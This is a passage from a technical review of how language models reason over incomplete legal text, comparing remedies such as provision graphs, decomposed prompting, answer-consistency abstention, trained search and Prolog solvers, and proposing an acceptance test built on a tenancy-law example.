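But Jing and colleagues don't report the balance of "yes" and "no" labels or the direction of the errors, so the explanation is a guess. The instructions for writing the questions allowed rewording that turns a "yes" into a "no", which may have evened out the labels. Some of the 510 wrong answers may also have been abstentions that the refusal count missed because they took an unexpected form.

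Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini did much better with the same kind of passage, scoring 73.26% and 61.26%. They may have used the passages better, or they may have tended to answer "yes" on a test where most of the correct answers were "yes". Counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers would show which. DeepSeek-v3.1's result is also weak evidence about reasoning models, because it can run with or without its reasoning mode and the study doesn't specify whether that mode was on.

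DeepSeek's score rose to 56.84% when the model received five passages drawn from the facts, the rules and the parties' legal roles. Refusals fell by 14 points and wrong answers by 19, so the missing material had apparently caused both.

### Can a model abstain too rarely and say "no" too often?

The studies differ in what they tested, which explains part of the disagreement:

| Study | Law? | Reasoning models? | Was a needed premise missing? | Main error |
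|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | No | Yes, paired with ordinary ones | Often | Answering anyway |
| Fan, Li and colleagues | No | Yes, alongside ordinary ones | Yes | Answering anyway |
| *InsufficiencyBench* | Yes | Not separated | In 144 of 202 items | Assuming facts, or hedging everywhere |
| *LexPilot* | Yes | Not separated | Yes | Predicting a verdict |
| Jung and colleagues | Yes | Yes, one pair and two adjustable models | In two of three conditions | Not identifying the missing provision |
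| Murugapandian | Yes | Yes, without ordinary ones | A controlling case, on some tasks | Following the statute alone |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, alongside ordinary ones | Often | Marking more factors unknown |
| Wardas | Yes | Yes, alongside ordinary ones | No | Reading ambiguity too critically |
| Al-Negheimish and colleagues | No | Yes, without ordinary ones | In half the problems | Reporting a gap that is not there |
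| Jing and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Often | Wrong answers of unknown direction |

The findings may be consistent, because a forced "no" is an answer rather than an abstention, even when the model gives it out of doubt over a missing definition. A model can therefore both abstain too rarely and say "no" too often. This is an inference, because none of these studies reports "yes" answers, "no" answers and abstentions separately for the same undecidable legal questions. *When Absence Is Evidence* did find the two errors together, on simpler questions.

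The published examples support a slightly different version of this idea, in which models treat the text as complete. This closed-world reading leads to "no" when the missing premise is something the rule requires, as in Gemini's answer about a legal obligation, and to "yes" when the missing premise would trigger an exception. Li and colleagues describe someone agreeing to ChatGPT's terms of use and expect most models to call the consent valid, although it would be invalid if the person were a child under 13 in the European Union. In Murugapandian's account, the models likewise admit the evidence because *Crawford*, the case that excludes it, is absent.

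If models treat the text as complete, that would also explain why Braun's study of acquiescence found no stable preference for the word "no" across languages. But it does not explain every case. DeepSeek-R1 guessed a fact in favour of the doctor's website, whereas a model that treated the text as complete would have found no contract.

To check whether models treat the text as complete, a tester can delete a fact that establishes a required element from one set of questions. In a second set, the tester can delete a fact that triggers an exception but leave the exception in the rule. Models that treat the text as complete should answer mostly "no" to the first set and mostly "yes" to the second. Models that simply lean towards "no" should answer "no" to both.

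### Other explanations

The prompt's instructions affect how models handle a missing premise. In Murugapandian's experiment, incomplete text hurt performance most when the prompt told the model to interpret the law strictly by its ordinary meaning, with a drop of up to 12.1 points for DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt told models to focus on fairness and real-world effects, the drop was as small as 3.8 points, for Gemini. Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt described when to abstain, without many more unnecessary abstentions. An instruction to rely on the supplied text, as in MASLegalBench, may also encourage a "no".

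Long chains convincingly explain the Prolog results but not most of the others. The school mathematics problems are a few sentences long, and DeepSeek-R1 still answered most of those that were missing a number. On a legal question with many linked provisions, a model could both overlook some of the premises it is given and assume others that are missing.

Excessive doubt may explain wrong answers about complete but ambiguous text, such as Wardas's employment clauses. It only partly fits the InsufficiencyBench results, because some responses there assumed the missing facts without mentioning them. In ContextLens, cases that the program decided by default account for only 11% to 16% of the errors of the three reasoning models analyzed.

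The answer format can produce a "no" when the model is only unsure. The program in ContextLens does this by rule, and a two-answer test such as MASLegalBench may push an unsure model to answer "no" itself. But format cannot explain the results of LexPilot, where the models could have pointed out the missing details in their advice but did so less than 8% of the time.

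## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A remedy has to match the cause of the error: permission to abstain doesn't restore a missed link, and better linking can't supply a missing rule. Each of the main remedies can also introduce an error of its own:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Remedy | New error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a linked provision | Search with a map of how provisions are linked | Reliance on a map that is incomplete or out of date |
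| The model has the provisions but doesn't connect them | Make it state the links, or merge separate analyses into one argument | A smooth argument that hides a gap |
| The model answers without the knowledge it needs | Compare two routes to the answer and abstain if they differ | Abstention on questions that have an answer |
| The rule exists outside the supplied text | Train the model to search | Reliance on the wrong rule |
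| The model makes mistakes when applying many rules | Translate the rules and facts into a program | "No" whenever the program lacks a fact |

### Mapping the links between provisions

In *LEGO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of Chinese civil law to help a language model find linked provisions. Legal experts spent seven months on it. The graph contains 409 cards, each stating one legal rule with its conditions, exceptions and effects. Weighted connections link the cards' concepts to 1,211 of the Civil Code's 1,260 articles.

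The experts also labelled relations between provisions. A prerequisite edge means one rule applies only if another is satisfied, an exception edge links a rule to a provision that can defeat it, and a priority edge shows which of two rules prevails. In a graph of the tenancy law, prerequisite edges would connect section 10 to section 2, and section 2 to regulation 4. An exception edge would connect section 10 to section 11, on unpaid rent.

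LEGO's search picks eight articles one at a time. It scores each candidate against the articles it has already chosen:

score = similarity + 0.55 × support + 0.18 × new rules − 0.06 × repeated rules

Similarity compares the article with the question, and support measures how strongly the most relevant cards point to the article. The last two terms count the relevant rules the article adds to the set and those the set already covers, so the formula favours an article on a different part of the problem over a third article with similar wording.

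A language model then receives the text of the eight articles without the graph, so it has to work out the links between them itself. It writes an answer in three parts: provisions, facts and conclusion. It has to state how the provisions relate to one another and which one controls the outcome, and check those relations before judging the answer options.

In their error analysis, Chen and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which the model verifies every prerequisite before drawing a conclusion. The published prompt asks only for a general "provision-relation self-check", so the results do not show what the stricter check would achieve. A strict check could also cause a default "no". If regulation 4 is missing and the model may apply section 10 only after confirming every prerequisite, it will conclude that section 10 does not apply. To avoid this, the check needs three results for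 each prerequisite: satisfied, not satisfied and unknown.

The main test used 723 questions from China's judicial examination. The number of hops is the number of provisions in the official explanation, and an answer counts as correct only if the model selects exactly the right options. LEGO used the small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off:

| System | 1 hop (342 questions) | 2 hops (215) | 3 hops (104) | 4 or more (62) | Overall |
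|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.23% | 37.67% | 29.81% | 29.03% | 37.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.23% | 39.53% | 41.35% | 32.26% | 39.97% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 25.44% | 27.44% | 26.92% | 16.13% | 25.45% |
| LEGO | 41.81% | 40.47% | 37.50% | 38.71% | 40.53% |

GPT-5 got 40% right on questions with one or two hops and 30% on questions with more hops, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Its accuracy fell from 41.23% on one-hop questions to 29.03% on the longest ones, but chance could explain that drop because the longest group had only 62 questions.

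GPT-5 had to recall every article from memory, while LEGO had eight articles in its prompt. Questions with more provisions require more recall, so the fall still doesn't show that GPT-5 had trouble joining provisions. LEGO's lead in the last group is six questions over GPT-5 and four over DeepSeek-V3, and its overall lead over either model is not statistically significant. LEGO clearly beat five other search systems that used Qwen3-8B, the best of them by nearly nine points.

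The graph may have contributed little. LEGO's search found 72.5% of the provisions in the official explanations, while a plain similarity search over the same articles found 68.4%. When Qwen3-8B answered from these results with a simple prompt, the two searches differed by only five correct answers out of 723. Chen and colleagues credit the graph with a gain of 4.7 points when combined with LEGO's prompt, but the comparison system searched larger blocks of text and found only 28% of the provisions. They did not test LEGO's prompt with the plain article search. That combination might achieve most of the gain without seven months of expert work.

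The evidence for the prompt is better. When Qwen3-8B received exactly the provisions in the official explanation, it scored 34.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 37.9% with IRAC and 41.2% with LEGO's prompt. The provisions were the same each time, so the gain came from how the model used them. Some of the gain may reflect exam technique, since the prompt also warns against selecting too many options and misreading questions that ask for the incorrect statement.

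These figures also show that a better search could improve this model's score only slightly. When LEGO retrieved the articles itself, the model answered only five fewer questions correctly than when the same prompt included the right provisions. Even with those provisions, the model got 59% of the questions wrong.

Chen and colleagues classified LEGO's 430 wrong answers by the first step that made the right answer unreachable:

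| First serious error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the wrong provision | 158 | 37% |
| Applied a rule without checking its prerequisites | 89 | 21% |
| Gave the wrong rule priority | 42 | 10% |
| Confused two legal concepts | 33 | 8% |
| Missed an exception | 30 | 7% |
| Contradicted its own reasoning | 21 | 5% |
| Treated a dependent right or duty as independent | 20 | 5% |
| Other | 37 | 9% |

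The errors involving prerequisites, priority, exceptions and dependence total 181, or 42%. These are the kinds of missed link that LEGO is meant to prevent. The team did not classify the other systems' errors, so we can't tell whether LEGO made missed links less common.

One published example shows how LEGO's search and prompt can complement each other. A delivery worker puts Wang's milk in Zhang's milk box, and Zhang, unaware of the mistake, throws it away. Someone who gains something without a legal basis must normally return it, but an exception protects a person who acted in good faith and no longer has the gain. With LEGO's prompt and an ordinary search, the model applied the general rule and missed the exception. With LEGO's search and an ordinary prompt, it answered that Zhang was liable for the damage. Only the full system reached the official answer, that Zhang did nothing legally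 wrong.

A graph like this covers one body of law. Experts would have to build another for each new field or jurisdiction, and update each one whenever the law changed.

### Joining separate analyses again

Splitting a long question into parts can cause the fragmentation it is meant to prevent. Suppose you ask a model to explain section 2 in one prompt and ask about regulation 4 in another. Both answers may be correct, but you haven't asked whether the tenant's complaint was a protected report, so that question goes unanswered unless a later step covers it.

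Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, measured the effect of separating the parts of a question. They gave nine models 1,433 general-knowledge questions without any documents. Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, by working through a list of sub-questions in a single response, and by answering each sub-question in a separate call. In the separate calls, the system inserted earlier answers into later sub-questions, but the model never saw the original question.

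The table shows the average change in accuracy over the study's six question sets, compared with answering directly:

| Model | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11.5 | +11.4 |

Splitting the question helped Llama a great deal, whether it answered the sub-questions in one response or in separate calls. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse when they answered the same sub-questions in one response, but they did worse with separate calls, even though the system passed the earlier answers along. This may be because a model given the whole question can detect when an intermediate answer doesn't fit.

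LegalOne, a family of models for Chinese law, includes a step that rejoins the parts. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) created training examples by having a larger model work through real cases in stages, each with its own prompt. To predict a judgment, for instance, the larger model finds the facts, identifies the issues, retrieves the rules, applies them and draws a conclusion. The resulting analyses may repeat one another or stop halfway, so the team advises against simply placing them end to end.

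A strong model receives all the analyses and the final conclusion and writes a single argument. The model must keep the conclusion and the key steps, put them in a logical order and remove digressions. Another model then scores the argument on several measures, including consistency and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The team discards any example that scores below 7 out of 10 on any measure.

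An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these examples and general ones scored 52.6% on the Chinese legal exam questions in JEC-QA, compared with 44.6% for the official Qwen3 model of the same size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained this way scored slightly lower than the official one (26.3% compared with 28.1%). Two further kinds of training raised the larger model's score to 62.4%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the merging step.

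The LEGO study provides little evidence that LegalOne is especially good at joining provisions. LegalOne-8B beat Qwen3-8B by 32% to 26% on questions with one or two hops, but only by 25% to 23% on longer ones. However, the models apparently answered without writing out an analysis, so LegalOne's training in connected arguments had little chance to help.

The merging step can also hide a missing link. The model that writes the merged argument is given the conclusion and has to preserve it, so it may add a connection that none of the separate analyses established. In the tenancy example, it might write "the Board, as an enforcement body" when none of the analyses had settled the Board's status. A tester should check that every step in the merged argument appears in one of the separate analyses or follows from them.

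LegalOne's training has a second risk. Before merging the analyses, a model rewrites them to remove references to the supplied sources, so that the rules read like its own knowledge. This prepares LegalOne for users who supply no statutes, but it might also teach LegalOne to state a rule that the supplied text doesn't contain.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

Madhwal and colleagues also split questions to detect when a model's answer is unreliable. If the direct answer differs from the answer reached through sub-questions, the system replies "I don't know". On one set of questions, this caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%.

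Comparing the two answers worked less well when a model gave the same wrong answer twice. GPT-5.1 did this often enough on the CRAG question set that asking "Are you sure?" detected errors better, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.53. Abstaining when either check flagged a possible error raised the F1 to 0.75. The comparison uses about 5.6 times as many tokens as answering directly, and it needs a reliable list of sub-questions, which people checked for every question in the main experiments.

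A simpler version compares two direct answers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) asked models to calculate the tax owed in 100 invented US cases. GPT-5 got 76 right and 24 wrong. When the system accepted an answer only if two attempts gave the same amount, it got 73 right and 9 wrong, and left 18 unanswered.

These results may not carry over to yes/no questions, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, while two wrong tax amounts usually differ. Madhwal and colleagues examined disagreements among frontier models and found that both answers were wrong in 67% of them. If those had been yes/no questions, the two answers would have matched and the system would have accepted the error.

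The method would also miss a default "no" that the model gives consistently. Without regulation 4, a model that treats the Board's unstated status as false will answer "no" when asked the main question directly. It will also answer "no" to the sub-question about the Board, and then "no" to the main question again. Because the two answers to the main question agree, the system doesn't abstain. The sub-question therefore needs "the text does not say" as a possible answer, and a later step has to carry that answer forward.

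Given the full text, a model might miss the link when it answers directly but find it through sub-questions. The two answers would then disagree and the system would abstain, although the correct answer is "yes". To handle missed links, the system should re-examine the sub-answers when the two answers disagree, before it abstains.

A debate among several models has a similar weakness if the system accepts any answer they agree on. If all the models answer "no" because the regulation is missing, the system accepts that answer without any debate.

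### Searching for the missing rule

If the missing rule exists elsewhere, a model can search for it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LRAS*, examined 705 questions from JEC-QA that a model had answered wrongly even though it could have searched. It had searched on only 202 of them (28.7%), and the search led to the right answer on 58.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models fail to recognise gaps in their knowledge, but their results only partly support this. If searching had worked equally well on the other 503 questions, it would have corrected about 144 more answers. About 500 of the 705 answers would still have been wrong, so most of the errors probably had another cause or needed a better search to correct them.

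LRAS trains a model to search in two stages. In the first, the model imitates 2,675 worked examples, many of which show when to search and how to use the results. The examples are based on questions that a much larger model did not always answer correctly. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers in the right format, using questions it gets right less than half the time.

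Across four Chinese legal test sets, the smallest model's average score rose from 45.2% to 59.6%, and the largest model's rose from 58.9% to 67.5%. The second stage greatly increased repeated searching. After the first stage, the models searched more than once on less than 3% of questions, but after the second, the smallest model did so on 49.7%.

On a harder set of questions, a model that chose its own searches got 49.2% right, compared with 39.0% when the system supplied search results automatically. LRAS searches the open web, where exam questions may appear with their answers, so some of the gain may come from finding those answers rather than the law.

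The training gives a model no reason to stop when a search finds nothing. A wrong answer in the right format gets a small reward, and "cannot be decided" can't get more, so guessing is never worse. The team also removed examples in which the search results did not support the answer, which left no examples in which the right response was to report that the rule was missing.

In the tenancy example, a model trained this way might find another city's list of enforcement bodies and apply it. A tester can check for this by giving the model a search tool that returns only irrelevant regulations, so that the correct answer remains "cannot be decided". If the user wants to know only what the supplied text settles, the model should not search.

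### Running the rules as a program

A more radical remedy is to move the reasoning out of the language model. The model translates the facts, and sometimes the statutes, into Prolog, and a separate program called a solver works out the answer. In principle, this helps with missed links because the solver tries every rule that could lead to the conclusion. It can't miss the effect of regulation 4 on section 10 if the translation contains both.

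The two main studies use SARA, a set of 376 invented cases based on nine edited sections of US tax law. The answer is yes or no in 276 cases and the amount of tax someone owes in the other 100. Experts have translated all the statutes and cases into Prolog, which gives testers reliable answers.

Jurayj and colleagues compared three methods on the 100 tax calculations. Their cost estimate assumes that the provider of the system pays for overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each case it passes to a professional. The results for GPT-5 are:

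| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| The model translates the statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| Experts translate the statutes, and the model translates the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

In the third method, the prompt also included the experts' translations of five similar cases. The model's own translation prevented 11 wrong answers but lost 23 correct ones. The reasoning model o3 did better at translating everything, rising from 56 correct answers to 75. But with the experts' translated statutes, ordinary models often translated the facts more accurately than reasoning models. For example, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 40.

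The system refuses when the program fails to run, takes more than ten seconds or produces output in the wrong format. Every SARA case has an answer, so the refusals in this table do not indicate a missing premise.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave the solver the experts' statutes, so the models translated only the facts and the question. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Type of question | Direct answer | With the solver |
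|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, without arithmetic | 90% | 81% |
| Yes/no, with arithmetic | 98% | 95% |
| Yes/no, with arithmetic, after changes to the rules and amounts | 73% | 95% |
| Tax owed | 80% | 83% |
| Tax owed, after changes to the rules and amounts | 74% | 89% |

The solver helped most when the questions were unlikely to match anything the model had learned in training. On yes/no questions without arithmetic, it lowered the scores of all 12 models by between 6 and 16 points. The tenancy question is closer to this type, since only one of its steps involves counting days. Scores may have dropped because the model left out facts when it translated the case, so the solver couldn't prove the conclusion. Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't report whether the wrong answers were mostly "no".

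Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so it has a closed-world reading built in. The tenancy law's definition of a protected report might look like this, where ":-" means "if":

```
protected_report(C) :- written(C), made_to(C, Body), enforcement_body(Body).
enforcement_body(city_housing_board).
enforcement_body(fire_department).
```

The second line is regulation 4, and the third is an invented addition. If a tester deletes the second line, Prolog can no longer prove that the complaint was a protected report, so it returns "false". A system that translates this as "no" then gives a default "no" without any mistake in its logic.

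If the tester also deletes the third line, no enforcement bodies are left. SWI-Prolog, the version of Prolog that Jurayj and colleagues used, then normally stops with an error because nothing defines the term. Their system would count that error as a refusal, so whether it refuses or answers "no" would depend on whether the program happens to mention the fire department.

To get a three-way answer, a developer can write separate rules for "section 10 bars the notice" and "section 10 does not bar the notice", and have the solver try to prove both. The second conclusion needs its own supporting facts, such as a notice after the 180 days or a complete list that excludes the Board. If the solver proves neither, the answer is "cannot be decided". If it proves both, the translation or the law contains a contradiction.

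*DeonticBench* (2026) provides many more questions for testing this kind of system, with 6,232 tasks and Prolog programs that testers can run and trace. Every task includes all the statutes and facts needed, so the set is well suited to testing whether a model applies and connects rules. To test how a model handles missing premises, a tester would have to delete some of that material and write new labels, because the existing programs would treat many of the gaps as "false".

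### An acceptance test

Before adopting a remedy, a tester should check that it corrects the original error without creating another. The tenancy example needs at least five versions:

| Version | Required answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, notice on 1 June | Yes | The system still misses the link, or abstains too readily |
| Without regulation 4, notice on 1 June | Cannot be decided, because the Board's status is unknown | It defaults to "no" or invents the rule |
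| Regulation 4 gives a complete list without the Board, notice on 1 June | No | It ignores the fact that the list is complete |
| Full text, notice on 1 December | No | It overlooks the 180-day limit |
| Without regulation 4, notice on 1 December | No | It abstains over a premise it doesn't need |

The system passes only if it gets all five right for the right reasons. On the full text, it should use regulation 4 to conclude that the complaint was a protected report. In the second version, it does not pass if it abstains but asks for the tenant's income or recommends a lawyer.

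One example is far too few to judge a remedy, so a tester needs many sets of matched versions from different areas of law. Average accuracy can be misleading here. The following invented results come from 60 sets, using only the first three versions:

| Correct answers out of 60 | Before | With a better search for linked provisions | With an instruction to abstain when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text: "yes" | 35 | 52 | 28 |
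| Premise deleted: "cannot be decided" | 8 | 9 | 47 |
| Complete list: "no" | 56 | 55 | 31 |
| Accuracy over all versions | 55% | 64% | 59% |
| Sets with all three versions right | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Although both remedies raise accuracy, neither should pass the check. The better search finds more links but barely changes the default "no", so it needs a second remedy for missing premises. The instruction to abstain mostly makes the model less likely to give any definite answer. It corrects 39 answers in the second row and loses 32 correct answers in the other two rows. A change in the response criterion alone would not reveal this drop in definite answers, because the criterion measures a leaning towards "yes" or "no" and the model now avoids both.

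The tester should also count how many sets each remedy fixes and how many it breaks. If a remedy fixes 14 sets and breaks 4, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it fixes 14 and breaks 8, chance would do so about 29% of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. Even a system that passes all 60 sets could have a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

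The test questions used for this decision should be new. Chen and colleagues refined LEGO's instructions by studying its errors, which is a sensible method, but a prompt adjusted to fit certain questions will usually do better on them than on users' questions. The tester should therefore keep the acceptance questions separate until the remedy is finished, and write a fresh set if the remedy fails and the developer changes it.
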